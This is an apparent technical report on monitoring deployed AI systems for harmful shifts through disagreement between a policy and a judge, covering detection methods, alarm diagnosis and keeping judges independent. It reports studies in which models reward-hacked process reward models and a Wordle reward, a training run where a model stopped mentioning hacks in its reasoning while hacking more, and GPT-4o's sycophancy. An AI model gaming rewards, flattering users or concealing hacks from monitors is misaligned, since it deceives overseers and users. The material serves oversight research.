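Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, introduced a method called Detectron. Covariate shift is a change in the inputs that leaves the right answer to each input the same. Detectron tries to find a second classifier that matches the deployed one on old data and contradicts it on new data. If such a classifier is easy to find, the old data do not settle the answers to the new inputs, and the deployed classifier's answers there may be unreliable. The test has five steps:

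1. Collect a small sample of new inputs, without labels.
2. Train a second classifier to give the correct labels on the original training data and to contradict the deployed classifier on the new inputs.
3. Remove the new inputs on which it succeeded and train another classifier on the rest, up to five in total. The disagreement rate is the share of new inputs on which at least one of them contradicts the deployed classifier.
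4. Run steps 2 and 3 on 100 samples of the same size from old data that the deployed classifier never saw.
5. Raise an alarm if the disagreement rate on the new inputs is higher than on 95% of the old samples.

Training gives priority to the old data. With 50 new inputs, each has a weight of 1/51, so disagreeing with the deployed classifier on all 50 counts for less than classifying one old example correctly. Step 4 is necessary because a flexible classifier can learn to disagree with another on part of any small sample, even when the distribution hasn't shifted.

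Ginsberg and colleagues tested Detectron on three shifts known to reduce accuracy: a newly collected set of everyday photographs (CIFAR-10.1), tissue slides from different hospitals (Camelyon17), and heart disease records from different health systems. The table shows how often each method detected the shift at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The entropy version of Detectron measures how uncertain the combined predictions are instead of counting contradictions.

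| Data | New inputs | Ordinary ensemble, disagreement | Detectron, disagreement | Detectron, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 10 | 23% | 37% | 35% |
| Photographs | 20 | 40% | 54% | 56% |
| Photographs | 50 | 74% | 83% | 92% |
| Tissue slides | 10 | 10% | 97% | 97% |
| Tissue slides | 20 | 11% | 100% | 100% |
| Tissue slides | 50 | 13% | 96% | 100% |
| Heart disease | 10 | 2% | 24% | 45% |
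| Heart disease | 20 | 0% | 57% | 88% |
| Heart disease | 50 | 32% | 82% | 100% |

The ordinary ensemble's members were trained on the same task, but not to disagree. On tissue slides, their disagreement was hardly better than chance at detecting distribution shift. Comparing a policy with a judge may have the same weakness, since those two aren't trained to disagree either.

For language models, the method fits the judge better than the policy, because choosing the better of two responses is a classification task with two labels. A team could train a second judge to match people's old comparisons but reverse the current judge's rankings on pairs from live traffic. If the second judge could reverse many more live pairs than held-out old pairs, the old comparisons would be a poor guide to live traffic, and the current judge's verdicts there would deserve less trust. But human comparisons are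 noisy, so a second judge could probably reverse many old pairs too, which would make a shift harder to detect.

The computation required is another obstacle. Each check can require training five new models, and the initial calibration can require 500. But the training can be short. In one experiment with photographs, about 10 batches were enough for nearly perfect detection, and training for too long made the second classifier disagree with the first on all data, old and new. A team could also reduce computation by retraining only the judge's last layer.

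#### A flaw in the training loss

Gradient descent can't directly maximize the number of contradictions, because that number changes in jumps. Detectron instead uses a smooth substitute that rewards the second classifier for spreading its probability evenly over every label except the deployed classifier's. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that with more than two labels, a classifier can optimize this substitute perfectly and still miss contradictions it should have made.

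Suppose there are five labels, old and new data count equally, and a certain input is twice as common in the new data as in the old. Contradicting the deployed classifier on this input adds more disagreement on the new data than on the old, so the ideal second classifier would do it. But the substitute is lowest when the second classifier gives the deployed classifier's label a probability of 1/3 and each of the other four labels 1/6, so the two classifiers still agree on the most probable label. With K labels, this unwanted agreement occurs whenever the input's frequency in the old data is between 1/(K − 1) and 1 times its frequency in the new data.

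Marchant and colleagues propose the loss −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the second classifier gives to the deployed classifier's label. The loss does not constrain how the remaining probability is divided among the other labels. They present a proof that it has the right optimum, but the example casts doubt on this. The new loss also sets p to 1/3, and an even split of the remaining two-thirds would again leave the deployed classifier's label the most probable. The loss allows the second classifier to concentrate on one alternative but does not seem to require it.

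The new loss still worked better in practice. Marchant and colleagues compared it with another earlier loss on 130 combinations of shift and model, and the new loss gave the larger disagreement in almost 80% of them. They also ran Detectron with both losses on the heart disease records, using five grades of severity as labels. Switching to the new loss raised the AUROC for telling shifted samples from unshifted ones from 0.82 to 0.91 with 10 new inputs, from 0.91 to 0.98 with 20, and from 0.995 to 1.000 with 50.

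The flaw could affect a judge that sorts responses into several grades, but it would not affect one that chooses between two responses, because the losses are identical when there are only two labels.

### Alarms for harmless shifts

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) raise the more basic objection that it may be possible to find a disagreeing classifier even when the deployed one is still right. In their example, a line perfectly separates two classes of points. The new points lie further to the right, and the line still classifies them all correctly. But a second line can match the first on the old points and then bend away through the new ones. The old data give no reason to prefer either line, so Detectron raises an alarm although no errors have occurred.

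The same could happen with a language model. Suppose users start writing in Spanish, which the policy handles well, but the judge was trained only on English comparisons. A second judge could fit every English comparison and rank Spanish answers in the opposite order from the first. The alarm would correctly indicate that the comparisons contain no evidence about Spanish, but it would not measure the quality of the policy's answers.

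Amoukou and colleagues propose predicting the deployed model's errors. A second model learns from old labeled data which inputs tend to produce large errors. The team picks a cutoff for its predictions above which most inputs do produce large errors, then tracks the share of live inputs above that cutoff. An alarm goes off when the share is clearly higher than it was in the old data.

On health survey data, this method raised few false alarms but missed many harmful shifts. With 2,000 live inputs, it detected 40% of the harmful shifts, and 2% of its alarms were false. With 8,593 inputs, those figures rose to 74% and 4%. Detectron detected 96% to 98% of the harmful shifts, but about 60% of its alarms were false.

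Harmless shifts probably explain only part of Detectron's poor result. In the 1,700 trials with 100 live inputs, no shift had begun yet, but Detectron still raised 1,126 alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it should have raised about 85, so its calibration seems to have failed in this setup. About 40% of the shifts generated from this dataset appear to have been harmful, so an alarm that always went off would have scored about the same as Detectron.

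The error-prediction method assumes that the share of inputs it flags wrongly does not rise after deployment. In the experiments, this held about half the time, and most violations were smaller than one percentage point. Amoukou and colleagues note that any number correlated with error could replace the error prediction. A score for disagreement between a policy and a judge is a natural candidate, but the assumption would be riskier with this score because a shift can also make the judge reject more good responses.

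### Monitoring without retraining

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, adapted Detectron for continuous use. Their method, D3M, needs no retraining and no access to the training data after deployment. This helps hospitals, for example, which may not be allowed to keep patient records on the device that runs the model.

D3M randomly varies the deployed classifier instead of searching for a second one. The classifier's last layer is probabilistic, so it gives each label a range of plausible scores instead of a single score. D3M samples from these ranges many times to get slightly different sets of predictions for the same batch of inputs. It compares each set with the classifier's usual predictions and records the largest disagreement rate. Before deployment, it does this for many batches of held-out old data. After deployment,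 it raises an alarm if a live batch's rate is above a chosen quantile of those baseline rates.

| Data | 10 new inputs | 20 new inputs | 50 new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Tissue slides | 89% | 93% | 99% |
| Heart disease | 38% | 25% | 69% |

These detection rates are close to Detectron's on the first two datasets, but they are noisy. On heart disease with 20 inputs, the standard deviation across ten runs was 28 percentage points, larger than the average detection rate. The comparison also probably favors D3M, because Nguyen and colleagues set D3M's false-alarm rate at 10%, while the Detectron figures they list are identical to those Ginsberg and colleagues published for a rate of 5%.

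A test on hospital records is more informative about harmless shifts. The classifier predicted whether a patient would die within 14 days. When trained on records from before 2018, it lost little or no accuracy on later years, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. When trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested on groups with growing shares of other ages, it became clearly less accurate, and D3M detected the change. This is the kind of evidence needed to evaluate a monitor, but two shifts are too few to establish that D3M can generally tell harmless shifts from harmful ones.

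A team could apply the same idea to a reward model by drawing many versions of its final layer and counting how often they reverse a ranking. But all the versions would rely on the same internal representation of the text, so if it omitted whatever made a response bad, they would probably all fail to detect it. Even in the classifier experiments, most draws matched the usual predictions, and Nguyen and colleagues had to add randomness to get enough variety.

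D3M also tests each batch separately. If each weekly batch has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. Amoukou and colleagues avoid this with a *confidence sequence*, a lower bound on the live rate that remains valid no matter how often someone checks it. The bound has to be looser than one for a single check, so it takes more data to raise an alarm.

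### Agreement as a predictor of accuracy

A team could ignore harmless shifts if it could estimate how accurate its model still is. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports a pattern among neural networks that makes such an estimate possible. For many shifts, plotting models' accuracy on new data against their accuracy on old data gives nearly a straight line, after a transformation that stretches values near 0% and 100%. The rates at which pairs of models agree on the old and new data fall on nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a team can fit the line to agreement rates and use it to estimate a model's accuracy on new data from its known accuracy on old data.

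Suppose one pair of models agrees on 90% of old inputs and 80% of new ones, and another pair agrees on 80% and 66%. Write Φ⁻¹ for the transformation, which is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Both pairs then fit

Φ⁻¹(new rate) = Φ⁻¹(old rate) − 0.44

and a model with 85% accuracy on old data should have about 72% on new data.

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested this on pretrained models, including language models fine-tuned to find answers in a passage. When the passages came from sources such as Reddit posts or Amazon reviews, the estimates differed from the true scores by 2% to 7% on average. Using the agreement rate as the estimate gave errors of 23% to 27%, more evidence that a raw disagreement rate is a poor measure of how often a model is wrong.

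The models must be diverse enough for the method to work. When they all came from the same base model, the error on Reddit passages was 3.5% if each model was given a different random final layer, and 9.6% if only the order of the training data changed. Language models built from different base models also followed the pattern.

The pattern fails on the tissue slides, where Detectron had its best results, so a shift can be easy to detect even when this method can't estimate its effect on accuracy. It also fails for pretrained models used without fine-tuning, and the 2024 paper did not test long written answers. In experiments with image classifiers, *Beyond Top-Class Agreement* (Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick, 2023) found that the pattern disappeared as the models' probabilities became less well calibrated.

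Schirmer and colleagues also compared the models' full probabilities instead of only their top choices. On shifts where the pattern was strong, one measure based on full probabilities estimated accuracy better than top choices did in 17 of 22 cases. When they included the weaker shifts, comparing top choices gave the lower median error on one of the two datasets (8% versus 10%). Margins may add information beyond a ranking, but only if the scores remain meaningful on the new inputs.

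A policy and one judge form a single pair, which is not enough to fit a line. Adding two more judges would give six pairs, counting pairs of judges. But judges are often prompted models that haven't been fine-tuned for the task, so the linear pattern may well not hold for them.

### A second language model's surprise

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) tested a form of disagreement on language models with 270 million to 8 billion parameters. One model answers a question, and a second model reads the answer in a single pass without generating text. The signal is the second model's perplexity, which is high when that model gives the answer's tokens low probabilities. For example, a Llama model said that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. A Qwen model gave "1942" a low probability, correctly flagging the answer as suspicious.

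On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, the second model's surprise identified wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The advantage was smaller on school mathematics problems (0.62 versus 0.58). On trivia questions without a supporting passage, the first model's own uncertainty was slightly better (0.78 versus 0.75).

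In mathematics, it worked much better to have the second model answer the question itself and then compare the two answers. This method had an AUROC of 0.90, but it takes far more computation. Asking the second model whether the first model's answer was right performed close to chance on most tasks, although larger models might do better.

The method failed when the two models seemed to have the same gaps in their knowledge. On trivia questions with a supporting passage, scoring Mistral's answers by how improbable they were under Qwen gave an AUROC of 0.42, worse than guessing, while Mistral's own uncertainty gave 0.85. A monitor should therefore record the policy's uncertainty as well as its disagreement with the judge. Gorbett and Jana also warn that the second model can assign low probability to a correct answer because of its wording, and the implied reward is similarly sensitive to wording.

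An AUROC of 0.73 is too low to judge individual answers reliably, but averaging the scores of many answers can reveal a change in the error rate. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, and only the share of wrong answers changes after deployment. At a 5% false-alarm rate, detecting a rise in the error rate from 20% to 30% with 80% probability takes about 900 answers, and detecting a rise from 20% to 40% takes about 230. Gorbett and Jana used fixed benchmarks, so it is unknown whether the scores would remain this stable on live traffic.

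### Changes that leave no disagreement

Disagreement cannot reveal a change that affects the policy and the judge in the same way. Suppose a government moves a tax deadline after both have finished training. When users ask about the deadline, the policy gives the old date and the judge approves it. The answer is now wrong, but the inputs and scores are the same as before the deadline moved.

Solozobov demonstrated this limit on about 590,000 online payments, using monitors that tracked the inputs, the classifier's scores and its uncertainty. The monitors detected every artificial shift that changed the inputs, but none that changed only the relationship between payments and fraud. The experiment did not include disagreement between models, but the same limit applies if neither model has received new information. A judge that looks up current facts, or a person who regularly checks a random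 sample of answers, could catch the wrong deadline.

### A procedure for live traffic

None of these studies compares a policy's implied preferences with a judge's scores on live traffic, so the following procedure is an inference from their results.

1. Before deployment, compute disagreement scores for about 2,000 trusted prompts as a fixed baseline, and set the threshold that 5% of them exceed.
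2. Each week, draw a random sample of live prompts, with at most one per user, because requests from the same user tend to be alike. Score them with the same versions of the policy, reference model and judge.
3. Compare the live scores with the baseline, using a test that allows for repeated checks.

The team could compare the whole distributions of baseline and live scores with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which the entropy version of Detectron uses. The test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With 2,000 baseline scores and 500 live ones, a gap of about 7 percentage points is significant at the 5% level. But the test also detects a fall in disagreement, so a rise in the share of scores above the threshold is closer to what the team wants to detect.

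#### Correcting for repeated checks

A running total can monitor that share continuously. Suppose the team wants to detect a rise to 10%. It treats any share up to 6% as normal, to allow for uncertainty in the baseline. The total starts at 1. Each prompt above the threshold multiplies it by 10/6, or about 1.67, and each prompt below multiplies it by 90/94, or about 0.96. If the true share is 6%, the average multiplier is exactly 1:

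0.06 × 10/6 + 0.94 × 90/94 = 1

As long as the true share stays at or below 6%, the total has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the team checks it. This follows from Ville's inequality, which Solozobov also recommends as a basis for continuous monitoring. If the share rises to 10%, the total typically reaches 20 after about 250 prompts.

The total shrinks while nothing is wrong, which delays later alarms. After 1,000 normal prompts, it would typically be around one ten-millionth, and it would have to recover that loss before a new shift could trigger an alarm. Amoukou and colleagues' method has a similar weakness because it averages over everything since deployment. The team could restart the total each week and raise the alarm level to 20 × 52 = 1,040, which keeps the chance of a false alarm over a year below 5%. Detecting a rise to 10% would then take about 580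 prompts within one week. Detecting a rise to 7% would take over 8,000, even with multipliers chosen for a rise of that size.

#### Extra model runs

The cost depends mainly on how many responses the team scores for each prompt. The table assumes 600 live prompts a week. The policy has already generated one response to each, and the team can log the policy's probabilities during generation.

| Design | Extra responses written | Reference-model passes | Judge passes |
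|---|---|---|---|
| Eight responses per prompt | 4,200 | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| Two responses per prompt | 600 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Original response only, scored by a second model's surprise | 0 | 0 | 600 |

For a service that answers a million prompts a week, even the first design would add only 0.4% more responses. With two responses per prompt, the policy and judge either agree or disagree on the order. They might disagree on 30% of ordinary prompts, so the running total would need different multipliers. The last design needs the least compute, but it doesn't rank responses or use the policy's implied preferences.

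#### Changes in the mix of requests

A harmless change in what users ask for could still set off the alarm. Suppose 13% of coding prompts and 3% of all others normally exceed the threshold. If coding makes up 20% of traffic, 5% of all prompts exceed it. If coding grows to 40%, that figure rises to 7%, even though the policy handles both kinds of prompt as before. Separate baselines and running totals for each type of request would prevent this false alarm, but the alarm levels would have to be higher to allow for the additional tests. A new type of request has no baseline, so people would have to check some of the policy's responses to it before the alarm could cover it.

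## Diagnosing an alarm and acting on it

An alarm is evidence only that the policy and the judge rank responses more differently than usual. At least six explanations are possible, and they call for different actions. For example, rolling back a policy because the judge can't assess Spanish would discard good training, and retraining the judge to accept padded answers would make things worse.

| Explanation | Example | Most useful check |
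|---|---|---|
| Wording effect in the implied reward | The policy ranks a good answer low because of a synonym | Rephrase the responses and score them again |
| Error by the judge | The judge rejects the harmless advice about recruitment | Consult a second judge |
| Reward hacking | The policy pads its answers | Compare earlier checkpoints |
| Wrongly learned goal | The policy always picks option A | Compare checkpoints on inputs where the goals conflict |
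| Unfamiliar input | Users start writing in Spanish | Compare checkpoints on old and new inputs |
| Question on which people differ | Some users want a long answer and others a short one | Ask several people |

More than one explanation can apply to the same alarm, since unfamiliar input often causes the judge's error. The checks below are listed from least to most effort. Apparently nobody has tried them in sequence on real alarms, so the suggestions for interpreting their results are inferences from experiments on single checks.

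### Rephrasing the response

The easiest check is to have a language model rewrite the flagged response without changing its meaning, then score the rewritten version. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used this check on a policy that had learned to exploit a process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution and not just its final answer. They trained the policy, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, with the score from Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B as its only reward. During training the score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%.

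They then gave the policy new problems and rephrased its solutions.

| Solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Policy after training | 0.641 |
| Policy after training, rephrased | 0.472 |

Rephrasing removed 0.169 points, or 43%, of the 0.395-point gain. Tiwari and colleagues attribute that share to style and the rest to content. But accuracy was so low that little of that content can have been correct reasoning, and they describe the solutions as elaborate but flawed. A gain that remains after rephrasing can therefore still come from reward hacking.

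Rephrasing alone probably doesn't explain the drop, because in a separate test on ordinary solutions it lowered a larger Skywork model's scores by only 0.02 on average. But the smaller model may be more sensitive to wording, so rephrasing the untrained policy's solutions as well would have made the experiment more convincing.

A second process reward model, from Qwen, is designed to find the first wrong step. The policy trained on it soon answered every problem with a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, and received a perfect score. A paraphrase of that sentence would contain no wrong step either, so this check would probably have missed the failure.

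To diagnose a disagreement alarm, a team should rescore the paraphrase with the training reward model as well as with the policy and the judge.

| What changes after rephrasing | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only the implied reward | Wording effect |
| Only the judge's score | Error by the judge |
| The implied reward and the training reward both fall | Reward hacking through style |
| Nothing much | A difference over content, which needs further checks |

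The implied reward needs special care here. Razin and colleagues found that it could rank original responses perfectly but their paraphrases almost entirely in the wrong order. Because another model writes the paraphrase, its log-ratio may also be lower even if the policy favors the content. The team should therefore paraphrase every response to the prompt several times, not just the flagged one. If the policy's ranking changes from one set of paraphrases to the next, wording is the likely cause of the alarm.

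### Consulting a second judge

If the disagreement is about content, a second judge can help show which side is wrong. In the earlier example, the policy is wrong on 20% of pairs, the judge is wrong on 25%, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 35 of 100 pairs, and the policy is at fault in 15 of those, or 43%. The table shows how the verdict of a second judge, also wrong on 25% of pairs, changes the probability that the policy is at fault. The correlation of 0.34 is the one SynthAVE found between language models from different families.

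| Errors of the two judges | Second judge agrees with the first | Second judge agrees with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 69% | 20% |
| Correlated at 0.34 | 55% | 20% |

When the two judges disagree, their verdicts cancel out because they are equally accurate, and the probability that the policy is wrong returns to its usual error rate of 20%. When they agree, a realistic amount of shared error means the second verdict adds only about half as much as it would if their errors were independent. A second judge is therefore more useful for dismissing a false alarm than for confirming that the policy is wrong.

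The process reward models show how much two judges can differ in what they detect. When Tiwari and colleagues inserted an unfounded assumption into a solution, the Qwen model's score fell by 0.78 on average and that of a 7-billion-parameter Skywork model fell by 0.15. When they deleted the question, the Qwen model's score fell by 0.07 and the Skywork model's by 0.20. The Skywork model estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, while the Qwen model detects mistakes. A second judge may therefore be more useful if it has a different task as well as different pretraining.

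### Comparing earlier checkpoints

The team can check whether training caused the problem by comparing the current policy with an earlier checkpoint. Both answer the same prompts, and a judge picks the better answer to each. Half the prompts should come from the trusted baseline and half from the live traffic that set off the alarm.

| Current policy on trusted prompts | Current policy on live prompts | Likely explanation |
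|---|---|---|
| Loses to the checkpoint | Loses to the checkpoint | Reward hacking |
| Wins | Loses | Wrongly learned goal, or a hack that only the live prompts allow |
| Wins | Wins | Unfamiliar input or an error by the judge |

With 400 prompts of each kind, the win rates are accurate to within about five percentage points. Reward hacking is even more likely if the training reward rose between the two checkpoints while the judge's verdicts became less favorable.

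#### The Wordle testbed

A simpler method would measure how far the policy has moved from a trusted version and treat a large distance as a sign of hacking. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* (2026) tests this idea on a half-billion-parameter Qwen model. In Wordle, a player has six guesses to find a hidden word, and colored tiles show which letters are right. The flawed reward was higher for a correct letter in the wrong place than for one in the right place, so a policy could increase its reward by delaying the solution. The true score was higher when the policy solved the puzzle quickly.

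The alarm used 2,000 games logged from a trusted policy. Each game received a weight w, the probability of its moves under the new policy divided by their probability under the logging policy. If the new policy would have played quite differently, a few games receive nearly all the weight. The effective sample size measures this, and in its usual form it is

(Σw)² / (n × Σw²)

where n is the number of games. Four games with equal weights give 1, and four games of which only one has any weight give 0.25. The alarm went off below 0.05. The last column of the table is the share of the new policy's moves that the trusted policy would almost never have made.

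| New policy | True score | Effective sample size | Alarm | Rare moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly different training | About the same | 0.64 | No | 5% |
| Trained on the flawed reward but did not hack it | About the same | 0.48 | No | 2% |
| Became a worse player | Lower | 0.12 | No | 12% |
| Became a much better player | Much higher | 0.03 | Yes | 1% |
| Three policies that hacked the reward | Lower | 0.00 | Yes | 15% to 16% |

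The alarm caught all three hacks, but it also went off for the best player and did not go off for one that had simply become worse. The researcher then compared one of the hacking policies with a harmless policy at a similar distance from the trusted policy. None of six diagnostics, including the effective sample size, met the researcher's preset standard for detecting hacking.

The share of rare moves separated the harmless policies from the others, but the researcher noticed this pattern only after seeing the results. The researcher also did not build a hacking policy that sticks to ordinary moves or a harmless one that favors rare moves, and either could contradict the pattern. The results come from a single random seed, and the hacking policies learned from a scripted player because seven attempts to produce hacking through reinforcement learning had failed. The experiments do show that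 the size of a change in a policy is a poor guide to whether the change is bad, though they don't test disagreement with a judge.

The testbed also has three practical lessons for comparing checkpoints:

- **Save checkpoints often.** In one of the failed attempts, the policy began to delay its solutions about two-thirds of the way through training, and average game length rose to the maximum of six turns. By the end it was back to 3.75 turns. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would have missed this.
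- **Use the same prompts for every checkpoint.** One policy seemed to be hacking because its true score had fallen by 0.051. The researcher then found that different policies had been playing with different hidden words. When two more policies trained by the same recipe played with matching words, their scores changed by only −0.002 and +0.002.
- **Choose a judge that measures enough.** One hacking policy solved 64.5% of puzzles, compared with 53% for the model it started from, but it took so long over them that its true score fell from 0.245 to 0.207. A judge that checked only whether the policy had solved the puzzle would have preferred it.

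### Asking people

Asking people is the most expensive check, and the only one that can show that a question has no agreed answer. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two collections of comparisons in which several annotators had judged each pair of responses. Annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other, not counting cases where everyone's preference was slight.

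Most of these disagreements weren't mistakes. In samples the researchers read closely, differences over length contributed to about 40% of cases, ambiguous prompts to about 20%, and errors in the responses to between 14% and 24%. In one disagreement over length, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and annotators disagreed over whether a 356-word answer was better than a 53-word one.

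Automatic judges rarely reveal that a question is contested. In the first collection, a prompted language model picked a winner in 73.8% of contested pairs and in 73.1% of pairs on which people agreed. The margins of ordinary reward models distinguished the two kinds of pair no better than chance (AUROC 0.40 to 0.49). Reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained to predict a range of scores did somewhat better (0.58 to 0.65). That is accurate enough to help decide which alarms to show to several people, but not to replace those people's judgments.

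The prompted judge also had consistent leanings on contested questions. When one response complied with a borderline request and the other refused, the judge chose the compliant one 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. On six ambiguous prompts where one model asked the user for clarification, the judge chose the other model's response five times. A policy whose developers trained it to ask for clarification could therefore set off many alarms without doing anything wrong.

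A single reviewer can't distinguish a contested question from a clear one. Suppose 70% of people would prefer the first of two responses. Three reviewers would still be unanimous 37% of the time, and five would be 17% of the time. If 95% of people would prefer the first response, three reviewers would be unanimous 86% of the time. Three opinions are a reasonable start, and a split among them is a reason to ask more people. Reviewers should judge independently and without seeing the scores, so that they don't just confirm the judge's verdict.

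#### A warning that lost to good measurements

A team may know about people's doubts about a model and still override them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such case. In April 2025, the company prepared an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update did well on its standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

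The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

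The favorable user test was weaker evidence than it seemed. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the test used the same kind of rating as one of its measures. If users tend to reward flattery, the training reward and the test share that error. The testers applied a different standard, as a judge with different training might.

One episode can't show how much weight testers' doubts deserve. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be harmless, and in this case their concern was about tone and style rather than sycophancy specifically. OpenAI changed its rules so that such doubts can block a release even when the measurements look good. A less drastic rule would treat them as an alarm and have people compare the old and new versions on the conversations that worried the testers.

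### Choosing a response

| Response | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | Alarms are few, or their cause is unclear | Too slow to protect the user who is waiting |
| Fallback answer | A bad response could do serious harm before anyone reviews it | Replaces many good answers when most alarms are false |
| Relabeling and retraining the judge | People mostly side with the policy | Requires a new baseline and threshold |
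| Rollback | An earlier version is clearly better on many prompts | Loses the improvements made since then |

A fallback answer might be a refusal, a reply from an older model or a message that a person will respond later. Whether to use one automatically depends on how often the alarm is right. Let q be the share of alarms that are correct, H the harm that a fallback prevents when the alarm is correct, and C the cost of replacing a good answer. The fallback is worthwhile on average if

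H / C > (1 − q) / q

In the earlier example of a policy that cheats in 0.8% of runs, only 11% of alarms were correct. The fallback would then be worthwhile only if the harm were at least about eight times the loss from replacing a good answer. This may be true of medical advice or of an agent about to delete files, but probably not of restaurant tips. When 62% of alarms are correct, the fallback is worthwhile even if the harm is only 0.6 times that loss.

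If the judge is at fault, retraining it is the right response. Selection experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that the contested cases are useful training data. The new labels should include cases where the judge was right, because a judge retrained only on its mistakes may learn to side with the policy in general. After retraining, the team has to measure the baseline again.

Rollback is the natural response to reward hacking, but the team also has to fix the reward, or further training will probably lead to the same result. Rollback does little for unfamiliar input, because the earlier version was usually trained on no more of it. If the policy learned the wrong goal, the team needs training examples in which the learned and intended goals call for different behavior. Until it has them, it can limit the policy to situations in which both goals call for the same behavior. A quick partial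 fix, such as OpenAI's changed instructions, is also useful while the team works on a slower, more complete one.

If a wording effect caused the alarm, the policy needs no correction, but the team could average the implied reward over several paraphrases in future. If the question is contested, someone has to decide what the policy should do. For instance, the policy could ask the user how long an answer they want. The monitor can then check whether the policy follows that decision.

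### Training the warning away

If a team responds to a high disagreement score by penalizing disagreement during training, the policy can reduce the penalty by adopting the judge's mistakes as well as by correcting its own.

The closest evidence concerns a different warning sign, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that gives the details. The run was small and contributed to no released model.

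| Measure | Change over training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the number of hacks grew by the same 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. A monitor that searched the reasoning for suspicious terms would have shown a large improvement while the model's behavior got worse. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacking about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

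The analogy with disagreement is imperfect because a model can stop writing about a shortcut and still take it, whereas the implied reward comes from the same probabilities that produce the policy's responses. Lowering the implied reward for a bad response makes that response less likely relative to the others. But the experiment with graph routes suggests that a penalty on prepared pairs can still leave the policy's own output almost unchanged.

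#### The case for penalizing disagreement

Penalizing disagreement can also improve a policy. Zhou's consistency training raised win rates, and the ensemble penalties in Coste's experiments prevented overoptimization. A simple model shows how the same penalty can both improve the policy and weaken the alarm.

Suppose training minimizes the weighted squared distances from the policy's implied margins to the training reward's margins, with weight 1 − w, and to the judge's margins, with weight w. Each implied margin is then the weighted average of the two. If the training reward and the judge have independent errors with variance 1, the policy's error has variance (1 − w)² + w², and its gap from the judge has variance 2(1 − w)². The policy's gap from a third scorer, which takes no part in training and has independent errors of the same variance, has variance (1 − w)² + w² + 1.

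| Weight on the judge, w | Policy's error | Gap from the judge used in training | Gap from a held-back judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 1.63 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 2.00 |

The penalty reduces the policy's error up to a weight of 0.5, because the errors of the training reward and the judge partly cancel. Beyond that weight, the policy increasingly copies the judge, and its error grows again while its gap from that judge shrinks to zero. The gap from the held-back judge rises and falls with the policy's actual error.

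The practical remedy is to use some judges in training and keep at least one out of it. If a team has three equally good judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.34, averaging all three gives an error variance 0.56 times that of a single judge, and averaging two gives 0.67 times. Holding one back therefore makes the training signal slightly worse but provides a working alarm. The held-back judge should differ from the others as much as possible in its data, base model and grading criteria.

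#### Keeping the judge independent

Leaving a judge out of the reward isn't enough if its verdicts influence training in other ways. The team shouldn't use them to select training examples or adjust the reward. It also shouldn't keep retraining the policy until the alarm stops. If the alarm catches 80% of faulty policies and the team produces five faulty versions in a row, the chance that at least one passes is 67%, assuming the results are independent. The team might then release that version, believing it had fixed the problem.

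An alarm is useful only if it can affect decisions, so the team has to make some use of the judge. After changing the training process in response to an alarm, the team can check the new policy with a judge that played no part in the diagnosis, or have people review a fresh random sample of responses. If the old judge's verdicts have gone into the training data, the team should treat it as a training judge from then on and keep a different judge out of training.
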